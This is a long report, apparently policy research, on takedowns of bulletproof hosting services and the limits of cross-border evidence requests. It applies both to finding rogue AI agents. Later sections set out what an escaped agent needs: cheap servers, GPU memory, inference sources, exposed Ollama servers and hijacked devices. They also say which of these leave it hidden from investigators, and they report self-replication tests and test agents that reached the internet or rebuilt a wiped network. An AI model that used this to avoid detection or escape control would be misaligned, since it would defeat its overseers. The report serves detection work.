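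The November sanctions mainly targeted Media Land, a Russian host, and three affiliated companies. The US and its allies also sanctioned its general director, Aleksandr Volosovik, who had advertised the business on criminal forums as "Yalishanda", according to Security Boulevard's *U.S., International Partners Target Bulletproof Hosting Services* (2025). Intel 471's *Actor yalishanda* (2023) describes the alias as prominent for the previous decade, and Intel 471 had known Volosovik's real name since 2017. The sanctions do not seem to have stopped the business, since Intel 471 found yalishanda's hosting service fully operational five months later, in April 2026. That service may have been only part of Media Land, so it is still unclear whether the company's own network moved or changed its name.

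Prosecutors had also known about some of these hosts for a long time. On July 14, 2026, a US attorney's office in Ohio unsealed a 2024 indictment of three Russians. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports that the indictment also charges the hosting services they ran, over attacks on banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure that caused more than $62 million in losses. Martin describes the three as alleged operators of Media Land. The charges had stayed secret for at least a year and a half, so investigators can evidently know a good deal about a host long before they act publicly, and the date of a takedown is a poor guide to when they began watching it.

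### The Russian case against yalishanda

A criminal case in Russia, unrelated to hosting, finally disrupted yalishanda. In late April 2026, a customer complained on the criminal forum Exploit that the service had been down for several days, and the forum banned yalishanda. Intel 471 then found a Russian court record, dated April 30, of an appeal against house arrest. The case concerned the illegal circulation of payment instruments and related fraud.

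The service used fast flux, in which a domain name points to a rapidly changing set of relay machines that pass visitors on to the real server. In June, Intel 471 rechecked the 2,240 customer domains on its list from April, when the service was working normally.

| Status in June 2026 | Domains | Share of the April list |
|---|---|---|
| Active, still on known yalishanda infrastructure | 1,156 | 52% |
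| Active elsewhere | 283 | 13% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

Intel 471 reports that about 80% of the domains still active in June remained on the old infrastructure, which is just over half of the April list. The 36% that went dark may overstate the damage, because criminals discard domains all the time and there is no figure for how many would have disappeared in two ordinary months. The count also leaves out any domains that customers added after April.

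Oddly, much of the service kept working while the operator was apparently under house arrest. Intel 471 suggests that someone else may have been maintaining part of it, or that customers were still using servers set up earlier, with nobody actively in charge. Some customers said on the forum that they meant to leave even though their servers still worked, possibly because they had lost confidence in yalishanda.

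Western investigators appear to have gained no records from the case. Any devices that Russian police took would be in Russia, which rarely shares such material with Western investigators. A host can therefore lose its operator while its customers' activity stays hidden from them.

### The seizure of Virtualine's domain

To seize a domain name, authorities get a court order and have the company that manages the name redirect it, usually to a police notice. American courts can order this for any .net address, wherever the host is located, because an American company runs that registry. But the domain is only where the host sells its services. Customers reach their servers through other addresses, and the seizure leaves the host's machines and records in place.

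In December 2025, Virtualine assigned an address to a forum that sold sexual images of adults and minors. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), complaints started in January and came from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, a US child protection organisation and a victim's lawyer. Virtualine kept the forum online and helped its operators build a second site. The department said Virtualine was still hosting that second site on the day of the seizure.

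The department also describes an "additional protection plan" that Virtualine advertised in March 2026. After an official request from law enforcement, Virtualine would move the customer's server to a shell company with no apparent connection to it and switch the server back on. An investigator who sent such a request would get no data and might lose track of the server.

By one measure, Virtualine was the most important host of its kind. TRM Labs found that it had received almost a fifth of all the illicit payments to bulletproof hosts that the company traced in 2026, as reported by Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*. TRM tracks dozens of these hosts, and others took in more money overall. The largest sources of direct payments to Virtualine in 2026 were:

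| Source of payments | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| A Russian drug marketplace | 44% |
| A sextortion scheme | 17% |
| A cryptocurrency mixer | 13% |
| Ransomware | 5% |
| Other cybercrime services | 3% |
| Malware | 2% |

These are shares of money, so they are a poor guide to how many servers each group rented. They also depend on TRM recognising the payer's wallet. A mixer pools many people's coins to obscure who paid whom, so the 13% from mixers could have come from almost anyone. TRM would not count a customer with a new wallet and no known crimes as illicit. Still, TRM assembled its figures without Virtualine's help, using transactions that remain public after the website has gone.

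TRM warned that seizing a domain does not prove that the operator has stopped working or that customers have lost their servers. The Russian trade publication CNews was less cautious, reporting in *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) that Virtualine lost most of its servers as well as its main domain. Both could be right, since TRM was writing about the domain and the Dutch police had also taken machines. Capstone Technologies Group relays that Virtualine remained partly online, but that few other networks still carried routes to its addresses, so much of what was left may have been unreachable. Authorities had not announced charges against Virtualine's operators at the time of the seizure.

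### The cases compared

| Host | Date and instrument | Years in operation before action | Effect | Records obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Business Network | Nov 2007: carriers dropped it | A few | Network vanished, customers scattered | None known |
| McColo | Nov 2008: carriers cut it off | About 4 | Spam down about 70%, back after four months | None from the disconnection |
| Zservers | Feb 2025: sanctions, server seizure | Unclear | Lost 127 servers | Whatever was readable on those servers |
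| Stark Industries | May 2025: sanctions; May 2026: two arrests, server seizure | About 3 | Another company took over the network, then police seized 800 servers | None from the sanctions; whatever was readable on the 800 servers |
| Aeza | July 2025: sanctions | Unclear | Moved addresses to a front company | None known |
| Media Land (yalishanda) | Nov 2025: sanctions; Apr 2026: Russian criminal case | More than 10 | Working five months after the sanctions; half of tracked domains still in place in June 2026 | None known outside Russia |
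| Virtualine | Oct 2026: domain and server seizure | At least 4 | Hundreds of virtual servers offline, some of the network still up | Data on more than 3,000 customers |

The hosts whose age is known had usually operated for three years or more before anyone acted against them. The figure for bulletproof hosts in general could be higher, because the table leaves out hosts that nobody has acted against, or lower, because small hosts that fail after a few months don't attract an international operation. The seven hosts in the table are famous because their customers harmed many people. The authorities would have had less reason to act against a host whose customers attracted less attention.

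### Whether the activity just moves

The usual objection to takedowns is that they merely displace the activity, and Intel 471 comes close to this view in its August 2026 survey of the market. A few veterans with good reputations had dominated bulletproof hosting for years. After a year of arrests, sanctions and seizures, former resellers and new brands were taking over their customers, and Intel 471 expected demand to be redistributed rather than eliminated. Silent Push, another security company, also describes a worldwide surge in providers and growing resilience to takedowns. Both companies sell threat-tracking services, so they have an interest in the threat persisting, but the histories of Stark, Aeza and StealC support their accounts.

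Moving after a takedown costs operators money, and investigators learn from each takedown. StealC's operators had to replace their servers after June and then lost more than 100 of them in November. Carsten Meywirth, the head of cybercrime at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, told reporters that anyone who rebuilds after a police action leaves new leads. Intel 471 thinks the newer hosts may at first be less resilient and worse at covering their tracks than the established ones they replace.

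The evidence on cost is limited. McColo is the only one of these cases with good measurements of harm before and after the takedown, and it is 18 years old. MaxiDed's thin margins are weak evidence that higher costs force hosts to close, because its owners had a more lucrative business that used its servers. A drug marketplace that can supply nearly half of a host's illicit income could probably pay more for hosting.

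There is better evidence that takedowns yield data, but only when police seize machines. In the Virtualine operation, police got information on thousands of customers. Disconnections and sanctions produced nothing comparable, and Western investigators are not known to have seen any data from the Russian case against yalishanda.

Some displaced customers moved to companies that answer legal requests. Of yalishanda's customer domains, 283 were active elsewhere in June. The largest group, 84, had moved to Cloudflare, a large American company that relays and protects web traffic. Others went to Amazon, Akamai, DigitalOcean and Vercel. Intel 471 stresses that this doesn't mean these companies knowingly support crime. Even if Cloudflare is only relaying traffic for a server elsewhere, it has to know that server's address. So for at least 30% of the domains that moved, the disruption brought the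 activity within reach of a company that might cooperate. Other customers went to Reg.ru, a Russian company from which Western investigators would probably get nothing.

Fragmentation has mixed effects on what investigators can learn. With customers spread over more hosts, each seizure exposes fewer of them. Established hosts may also start accepting customers only by referral. One veteran, ccweb, appears to have done this in mid-2025, although no takedown had affected it directly and its reasons are unknown. Investigators find hosts partly through their advertising, so private hosts are harder to find. But TRM's figures suggest that the market was still fairly concentrated in 2026, at least by illicit income, since one host among dozens took almost a fifth of it.

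Hosting capacity seems to move elsewhere after a takedown. Takedowns can still be useful, because a seizure can expose years of past activity even if every customer is back online within a week. For anyone trying to measure hidden activity, that exposure may matter more than the interruption to service.

### How far this applies to AI agents

All of these cases involved human customers, and an agent population might recover faster. Spam took four months to return after McColo, partly because people had to notice the problem, agree on what to do, find suppliers and rebuild. An agent with money and a working account elsewhere could do much of this in hours. Even Rustock's human operators needed only half a day of renewed connection to move their control servers. If copies of an agent were already running on several hosts, taking down one host would remove only the copies there, and the rest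 would keep running.

Other delays would remain. An agent would still need a supplier to accept its payment and provide a suitable machine, and it would have to transfer a model's files or find a copy at the new location. It might also be worse than an experienced criminal at getting into a market that depends on reputation and personal recommendations. No one has measured how long a displaced agent would take to resettle, and the recovery times in the table can't be used to forecast it.

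The effect of a takedown would depend heavily on how the agents were organised. McColo's disconnection had such a large effect because a huge number of hijacked machines relied on a few control servers. Agents would have the same weakness if they all sent their requests to one machine running a shared model, but not if each ran its own small model.

The threat of prison may discourage the owners and customers of a bulletproof host, and it would discourage a criminal who uses agents, but a rogue agent has no operator to arrest. Even removing the person who runs the host might not stop the agent, since half of yalishanda's tracked domains were still in place two months after his service faltered, possibly with nobody in charge.

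Seized machines could reveal as much about agents as about people, and perhaps more. A customer record might contain only a wallet and a made-up name, but the disk could hold the program that directs the agent, its instructions, and a log of its actions, unless the agent had encrypted or deleted them. But police search seized servers for evidence of the crimes they are investigating, and they could easily miss a short script that calls a language model when it is stored among stolen passwords and malware.

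It is unclear whether anyone has searched a seized bulletproof server for a rogue agent. The Dutch police hold about 50 physical servers that ran hundreds of virtual ones until late October 2026, when capable agents were already in wide use. Searching their disks for agent software would give a direct count of the agents on one bulletproof host, but the sample would be skewed because police chose the host for its customers' crimes.

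## How hosting data crosses borders and where it stops

Dutch police could seize Virtualine's servers because the servers were in the Netherlands. Investigators who want records from a host abroad usually have to ask another government. That government may take months, refuse, or find that the host kept no records.

Suppose the shop owner whose website logged thousands of password guesses goes to the police in an EU country. A prosecutor opens a case and traces the IP address to a foreign host. The prosecutor wants the name, email address, payment details and login history of the host's customer.

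### Mutual legal assistance

Mutual legal assistance is the formal process one country uses to collect evidence for another's criminal case, usually under a treaty. The prosecutor writes a request setting out the facts, the suspected offence and the records needed. A central authority, often in the justice ministry, checks the request, has it translated and sends it to its counterpart abroad. The counterpart checks that the treaty covers the request and that no grounds for refusal, such as national security, apply. Many countries also require the conduct to be a crime under their own law. A local prosecutor or court then orders the host to produce the records, which go back through the same offices.

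There seem to be no published times for the individual steps. For the whole process, Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance* cites 6 to 24 months, from a Council of Europe committee's assessment in 2013 and 2014. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) includes a more recent survey, which covers requests made in 2024 but gives no average time. Of the 63 responses from judges and prosecutors in the EU, 73% listed slowness as a main problem with requests to countries outside the EU, and 37% listed partial replies.

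In the same survey, 41% of respondents said that data they wanted from a foreign provider was already gone when they submitted a request. Another 43% had made no such requests that year, so about seven in ten of those who had made requests had this problem at least once.

The process is also only for criminal cases. A researcher or an AI company that suspects a rogue agent is running on a foreign server can't use it, and a prosecutor can use it only if there is an offence to investigate. An agent that guesses passwords is committing an offence, but one that only writes code and pays its bills might not be.

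Even a complete reply may not identify the customer. If the host rented the server to a reseller in a third country, the prosecutor gets only the reseller's name and has to make a new request in that country.

### Faster routes

Asking the host directly is often the quickest option. In Europol's part of the survey, 57% of EU police respondents said they used direct requests most, compared with 14% for legal assistance. One officer had obtained copies of servers and basic customer data this way from countries outside the EU, in a case where legal assistance would have been too slow to help.

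Direct requests usually depend on the company choosing to cooperate, and a bulletproof host might warn its customer instead. Europol and Eurojust put the success rate of EU requests at 76% in 2024, but that figure comes from eight large online companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok, so it is a poor guide to how hosting companies respond. The law in the prosecutor's own country may also rule out a direct request. German respondents said they could contact providers directly only where that is permitted, as in the EU or the US, and otherwise had to use legal assistance.

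The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, had 82 parties on June 2, 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Each party must run a 24-hour contact point. Through these contact points, the prosecutor can ask for the host's data to be preserved for at least 60 days, which allows time for the formal request. Preservation makes it unlawful for the host to delete the evidence but doesn't let the prosecutor read it.

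A second protocol to the convention would let investigators ask foreign providers directly for customer details, and would speed up cooperation in emergencies. It needs five parties to take effect. In June it had four, and another 48 countries had signed it without becoming parties.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control when US investigators have the right legal order, even if the data is stored abroad. If a Russian reseller rents servers in Singapore from an American cloud company, US investigators can seek the data from the American company. The act also allows the US to make agreements with other governments that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. The agreement with the UK took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. Partner governments must meet standards on privacy and the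 rule of law, so the countries that are hardest to get data from are unlikely to qualify.

Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one member country to send binding orders to providers in another. Providers have 10 days to produce data, or 8 hours in an emergency, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. Authorities can also order them to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force* notes that the rules cover hosting companies and domain registrars. They do not apply in Denmark. Foreign companies that offer services in the EU must name a representative there, though a bulletproof host may ignore that duty.

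In March 2026, the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the directive that accompanies the e-Evidence Regulation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). The Netherlands and many other countries still had significant gaps when the regulation took effect, according to the law firm Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026). The Dutch gaps matter here because many of the abused servers that police have found were in Dutch data centres.

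### Growth while investigators wait

Delay does more damage if the agents under investigation are multiplying. A population that doubles every *T* days grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* days. If it doubles every 30 days, 100 agents become 800 during a data request that takes 90 days.

| Time until the records arrive | Growth if the population doubles every 30 days | Growth if it doubles every 90 days |
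|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (EU emergency order) | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |
| 10 days (ordinary EU order) | 1.26 times | 1.08 times |
| 90 days | 8 times | 2 times |
| 180 days | 64 times | 4 times |
| 360 days | 4,096 times | 16 times |

If the number of agents grows from 100 to 800 during the 90 days a records request takes, records that show only the agents running on the day of the request cover at most 12.5% of the 800. Investigators would have to shut down seven in every eight agents to get back to the original number. If the reply leads to a reseller in another country and the second request also takes 90 days, the population will have grown 64-fold by the time the second reply arrives, assuming the same growth rate.

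These doubling times are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast a population of rogue agents grows outside a test. Doubling every 30 days couldn't last, because it would turn one agent into about 21 million in two years, and the agents would probably run out of money or usable machines long before then. Growth would also make them easier to notice, because 800 agents give victims and hosts more chances to spot something than 100 do.

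If the population isn't growing, delay matters mainly because customers leave and hosts delete logs. Many of MaxiDed's customers leased abuse-tolerant servers so briefly that they would have left before a 90-day request was complete.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually give some Western investigators a new way to seek evidence from Russia and China, which have both signed it. Its parties would have to help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, though they could refuse on certain grounds. The convention will take effect 90 days after 40 countries have ratified it, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp 2026) reports that it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications on December 4, 2026.

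The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The UK, Australia, Canada, the EU and about two-thirds of its member states have signed, including Germany and the Netherlands. The United States has not signed, so US investigators couldn't use the convention even if Russia ratified it. Russia, which proposed the convention, planned to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026 and ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

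Ratification may change little in practice for a country that has no cooperation agreement with Vietnam, because Vietnam declared that it would apply the convention on the basis of such agreements and reciprocity.

Many critics worry that governments will share too much. Propp sees the UN's January meeting on whether to negotiate an additional protocol as another opening for Russia to promote state control of information. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) explains that governments haven't agreed on how far outside groups may take part in the convention's meetings. A treaty that helped a Dutch prosecutor get records from Moscow could also help Moscow get a dissident's records from a Dutch host, so Western governments have good reason to keep the right to refuse requests.

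### Chinese restrictions on sharing data

If the prosecutor's suspect server is in China, the host needs the Chinese government's permission to hand over the records. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored on the mainland to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. According to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), a company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) if the consequences are serious, and can lose its business licence. The maximum fine for refusing to give data to Chinese police or security agencies is 500,000 yuan, a tenth as much.

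A 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance already required official consent before anyone in China could give evidence to a foreign country for a criminal case. The law firm Willkie (2018) calls it a "blocking statute". Foreign requests go through a liaison body, usually the Ministry of Justice, to the Chinese authority responsible for that type of assistance, and then to the office that carries them out. There is no general time limit, and practitioners told the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2024) that a case typically takes six months to a year and sometimes several years.

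Neither law rules out cooperation. By 2018, China had legal assistance treaties with the US, the UK and 39 other jurisdictions, according to Conventus Law (2018). The British treaty, published by the UK government (2016), commits both sides to the "widest mutual legal assistance" and covers documents and records. There seem to be no public figures on how often China approves requests for hosting data, so it is hard to tell how closely China fits the definition of a non-cooperating jurisdiction.

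Article 36 concerns foreign courts and law enforcement, so it doesn't stop a Chinese host from suspending a server after the shop owner complains. It also doesn't cover data that a Chinese company stores in Frankfurt, although the 2018 law might still restrict what the company's staff in China can provide.

The EU has a milder rule. Under Article 48 of its General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Companies may still have other legal grounds for sharing the data, and they don't need government approval each time.

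### Russia and places with only a registered company

Russia has never joined the Budapest Convention. It objected mainly to a provision that lets investigators access data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if someone entitled to disclose the data consents. The United States can formally request legal assistance from Russia under a treaty that took effect in 2002. But cooperation on cybercrime largely broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Western investigators will probably get little from a request about a Russian host.

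Requests for data can also fail in places that have no reason to protect the host. In Dominica, where MaxiDed was registered, the company registry might supply the name of a director, possibly a stand-in, and the address of an agent who handles the company's post, but it would have no customer records or server logs.

Seychelles, a traditional home for such companies, has an invitation to join the Budapest Convention that is valid until June 2030. Joining would make it easier for investigators to send requests there, but the companies registered there would have no more to hand over. Shell companies in the United Kingdom might likewise answer a request promptly and still have nothing useful to provide.

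### Four reasons a request fails

An investigator who gets no useful answer may not know why, because refusal, delay, lack of capacity and lack of records can look much the same from abroad. The reason affects what investigators could still find out later.

| Reason | Example | Do the records exist? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A government protects a host or objects to the case | Usually | A political agreement, or another company that holds the same data |
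| Delay | A reply takes a year | At first, but the host may delete them | Early preservation and direct orders |
| Lack of capacity | No official has the time or skill to handle the request | Often | Staff and training |
| No records | The company exists only on paper, or the host keeps no logs | No | Record-keeping rules, or access to the server while it is running |

These problems also occur outside China, Russia and small island states. In the 2024 survey, 6% of EU judges and prosecutors listed US interpretations of free speech among their main problems with legal assistance outside the EU. On the requesting side, 42% of the EU police respondents had never had training on cross-border requests for electronic evidence.

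Western hosts may also have no records to hand over. The EU's top court struck down the bloc's data retention law in 2014, and national rules now vary. Europol and Eurojust note that the new e-Evidence rules don't solve this, because a production order covers only data a company has kept. Chinese law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, so a Chinese host may have better records than a European one.

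MaxiDed's records and Rapid7's scan of open Ollama servers showed that many of the servers investigators want to examine are in the West. The most common location for MaxiDed's servers was Moldova, which is a party to the Budapest Convention. A Moldovan survey respondent said court orders for providers in other countries have to go through legal assistance.

### What the Chinese and Russian governments can see

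A government that doesn't share hosting data may still collect a lot of it. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to check the identity of customers who sign up for internet access, domain names and several other services. The country's Data Security Law requires companies to report data security incidents to the authorities and to cooperate when police or security agencies lawfully request data. A Chinese investigator could therefore use the address in the shop owner's log to get the customer's name and connection history without involving another country.

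These rules don't guarantee that the name on an account is right. Customers can use borrowed or stolen identities, and if an agent has broken into a server, the account belongs to the victim. Logs may also be deleted before a foreign investigator can get them. If a Chinese host keeps logs only for the required six months and a legal assistance request takes a year, the relevant entries will be gone unless someone has them preserved.

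Russia's interception system, SORM, gives the country's security services direct access to communications through equipment that operators must install. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian law did not require officers to show an operator a court order before intercepting communications, and that the system lacked adequate safeguards against abuse. A 2016 law requires telecom operators to keep the content of communications for up to six months and connection records for three years. Since early 2024, Russia has also required hosting companies to join a state register, identify their customers and meet security service requirements.

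A Russian bulletproof host may therefore offer customers less privacy from the Russian state than its advertising implies, although it is unclear how strictly such hosts follow these rules. Encryption also limits what interception can reveal, so the security services would probably need access to the server itself to find the program directing an agent.

There is no public evidence that the Chinese or Russian government systematically searches hosted servers for rogue agents. Their monitoring might record an agent's connections without anyone realising that an agent made them. If officials recognised an agent but told nobody outside their government, its activity would remain in the blind spot. The same applies to Western intelligence agencies, which also collect foreign communications and keep much of what they learn secret.

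### When a government would act or tell others

A government would have the strongest reason to stop a rogue agent that was damaging its own banks, public services or censorship system, and it could do so without telling anyone. Russia's case against yalishanda, for example, disrupted a hosting service, but Russia is not known to have given Western investigators any records.

Warning other governments makes more sense if the agent is spreading across borders, or if they might mistake its attacks for a state operation. A Chinese official who knew that an agent on a Chinese server was attacking American power companies would have good reason to tell the US government that the Chinese government hadn't ordered the attacks. But a warning could reveal how China monitors its networks, or embarrass a Chinese developer whose agent had escaped. If the agent was harming only a rival country, officials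 might prefer to watch and learn from it.

Russia has occasionally acted on information from the West. In January 2022, a few weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its security service announced raids on members of the ransomware group REvil and said it had acted at the request of US authorities. Russian authorities can therefore move against cybercriminals when relations make it worthwhile, but the raids are weak evidence of how they would treat a rogue agent now.

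After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced in separate statements that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Before the summit, officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

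Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The US and Chinese governments also don't appear to have published a definition of an incident or committed to sharing server records. A warning that an agent was active would still help, because it would tell the other side what to look for. Whether either government would use the channel to report a rogue agent on its own territory may depend on how much the two have already dealt with each other on smaller incidents.

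Informal contacts might work sooner. Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and national computer emergency teams exchange technical warnings. These contacts can pass on an internet address or a description of an agent's behaviour, but the scientists cannot order a host to produce records. No comparable AI incident channel between Russia and Western governments seems to be public.

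## What an agent needs from a host and what each need reveals

Investigators who can't get a host's records may not need them if the agent also depends on a company that will share what it sees. An agent on an uncooperative host needs a machine to run its directing program, a source of inference, and either the money to pay for both or a way to get them by breaking in. Any bulletproof host can run the directing program. Inference is harder to get, and using it often gives another company a full view of the agent.

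### The directing program

The directing program spends most of its time waiting for the model's replies, so a cheap virtual server is enough. On MaxiDed, a virtual server that allowed abuse typically cost $35 a month.

The program also produces little traffic. One agent that researchers caught in March 2026 sent its model a prompt of about 140,000 characters and was instructed to take at least 2,000 steps. Such programs usually resend everything with each request, so the agent would upload at least 280 megabytes over the whole task, about as much data as a few minutes of high-definition video. A host might never notice this, but whoever runs the model receives all of it.

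### How much memory a model takes

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. A computer has to hold all of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. The memory they take is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Users can compress them to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but reduces quality somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and one with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB. Data-centre graphics processors for AI, such as Nvidia's H100, commonly have 80 GB each, so the trillion-parameter model needs at least seven. It also needs working memory for the text it is handling, and agents handle a lot of text.

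The formula closely matches a measured case. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research ran Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on two H100s. The model's files took up about 119 GB, and the formula gives 122 GB at 8 bits per parameter.

GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Anthropic researchers used in tests in October 2026, is among the stronger open-weight models. The earlier GLM-5 has about 744 billion parameters. If GLM-5.2 is about the same size, its weights take up about 372 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

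| Model size | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | 80 GB processors needed, before working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 4 | 7 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | 1 |
| 122 billion | 8 | 122 GB | 2 |
| 744 billion | 4 | 372 GB | 5 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 7 |

Palisade put the cost of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, five H100s would cost about $9,000 to $15,000 a month. A single A100, an older processor that can run a 27-billion-parameter model, costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. Several agents can share one model, so the cost per agent may be much lower.

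### Do bulletproof hosts have graphics processors?

It is unclear whether bulletproof hosts rent out graphics processors, and nobody seems to have published a count. MaxiDed's records end in 2018, before there was much demand for running language models. TRM's payment data shows who paid Virtualine but not what hardware they rented.

A bulletproof host could probably obtain H100s the way MaxiDed's merchants obtained ordinary servers, by renting them from a legitimate company once a customer had paid. But the customer would bear the risk of an early cut-off, as MaxiDed's customers did. Losing a month's rent on five H100s would cost thousands of dollars, compared with $35 for an ordinary server. A host that owned the H100s would risk losing them in a police raid.

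An inventory of the servers that Dutch police seized in the Stark and Virtualine cases would show whether any had processors suitable for AI.

An agent can also use a model on a machine without graphics processors, but slowly. To produce each token, a computer has to read all the weights involved from memory. For a single conversation, this sets an approximate speed limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed (GB per second) ÷ weights read per token (GB)

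An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second, which limits it to about 96 tokens a second on the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A modest server that reads 50 GB a second is limited to 1.4. A 500-token reply would take at least five seconds on the H100 and about six minutes on the server. Some models run faster because they use only part of their weights for each token, but the machine still has to hold all the weights in memory.

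Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, took this much further in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* by spreading a model across 15 Android TV boxes. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, each box cost $55 and had 4 GB of memory. Together the boxes ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. The very active agent that Bollinger and colleagues described would need almost 150 such groups to produce its 5 million tokens a day.

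According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman also estimated that a network of two million hijacked devices, about the size of a real one called Kimwolf, could run 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second. That is roughly the output of 40 H100s. The measured speed implies about 52,000 tokens a second. Even the higher figure would support only about 1,400 very active agents, so a huge number of hijacked devices might hide fairly little agent activity.

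### Who sees the agent through its inference

An agent without its own model has to send its requests to someone else's, and the choice of model largely determines who can see the agent.

| Source of inference | Who could read the prompts and replies | Would they share them with Western investigators? |
|---|---|---|
| A Western developer's service | The developer, and often any reseller in between | Probably, if they notice the agent and have kept records |
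| A Chinese developer's service | The developer, and Chinese authorities on request | Official approval needed for data stored in mainland China |
| Rented processors | The provider, if it inspects the machine | Depends on the provider and its country |
| Somebody else's exposed or hijacked model server | The server's owner, and perhaps the company hosting it | Often willing, but unaware of the agent |
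| A bulletproof host's own processors | The host | No |

Suppose an agent's directing program runs on a Russian bulletproof host and calls a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The host can refuse every request for its records, but the agent is outside the blind spot because the model's developer still receives its instructions, the results of its commands and each decision about its next step. If the calls go through a reseller, the developer might see only the reseller's address and account, but the text still reaches the model.

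Developers don't always notice what is in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI's test agents rebuilt their message-board network within two days of the accidental wipe, and Axios reports that researchers found both boards only when they later analysed the agents' behaviour. Both companies were looking at their own tests, and finding a rogue agent among millions of paying customers would probably be harder.

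A Chinese developer sees just as much of an agent that uses its service, but it would need official approval to give prompts stored in mainland China to a foreign investigator. An agent using a Chinese model may instead be visible to a Western company, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and companies elsewhere also sell access to them.

Companies that rent out processors are less able to spot an agent. A customer's prompts go to a model the customer installed, so the provider has no reason to store them. The provider can see the account, the payments and how hard the processors are working, but these would look the same for an honest business. Palisade's researchers say copies of a model are similarly hard to detect, because large transfers of model files and long-running inference are routine in this industry.

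The strongest models are the hardest to use without being noticed. The best closed models run only on servers that their developers or business partners control, unless someone steals the weights. The largest open-weight models need several expensive processors, which usually belong to a legitimate company. An agent that used only a small model would depend on fewer outsiders, but it would make more mistakes.

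### Other people's model servers

An agent could also use an Ollama server that its owner has left open to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such hosts over 293 days, in 130 countries and on 4,032 autonomous systems.

Far fewer hosts were available at any one time. The scanners saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced three-quarters of all observations. Home internet addresses also change, so the total probably counts some machines more than once. The most useful hosts for an agent would be the roughly 5,000 that ran models able to call tools and were online 87% of the time on average.

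Most of these servers offered small models. The most common size, found on 26% of hosts, was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Of the model formats the scan recorded, both compressed and uncompressed, 72% used 4 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, a model of this size takes up 4 to 7 GB by the formula above. These models are smaller than the ones that completed Palisade's replication test, although Zhou and Freeman found that a 9-billion-parameter model could do much of the work of setting up a copy.

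These servers are spread across ordinary networks. SentinelLABS attributed 32% of the hosts to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telecom and residential networks. It could not classify 16%. A cloud company can contact its customer or switch off the machine, but there may be nobody who can do either for a server in someone's home.

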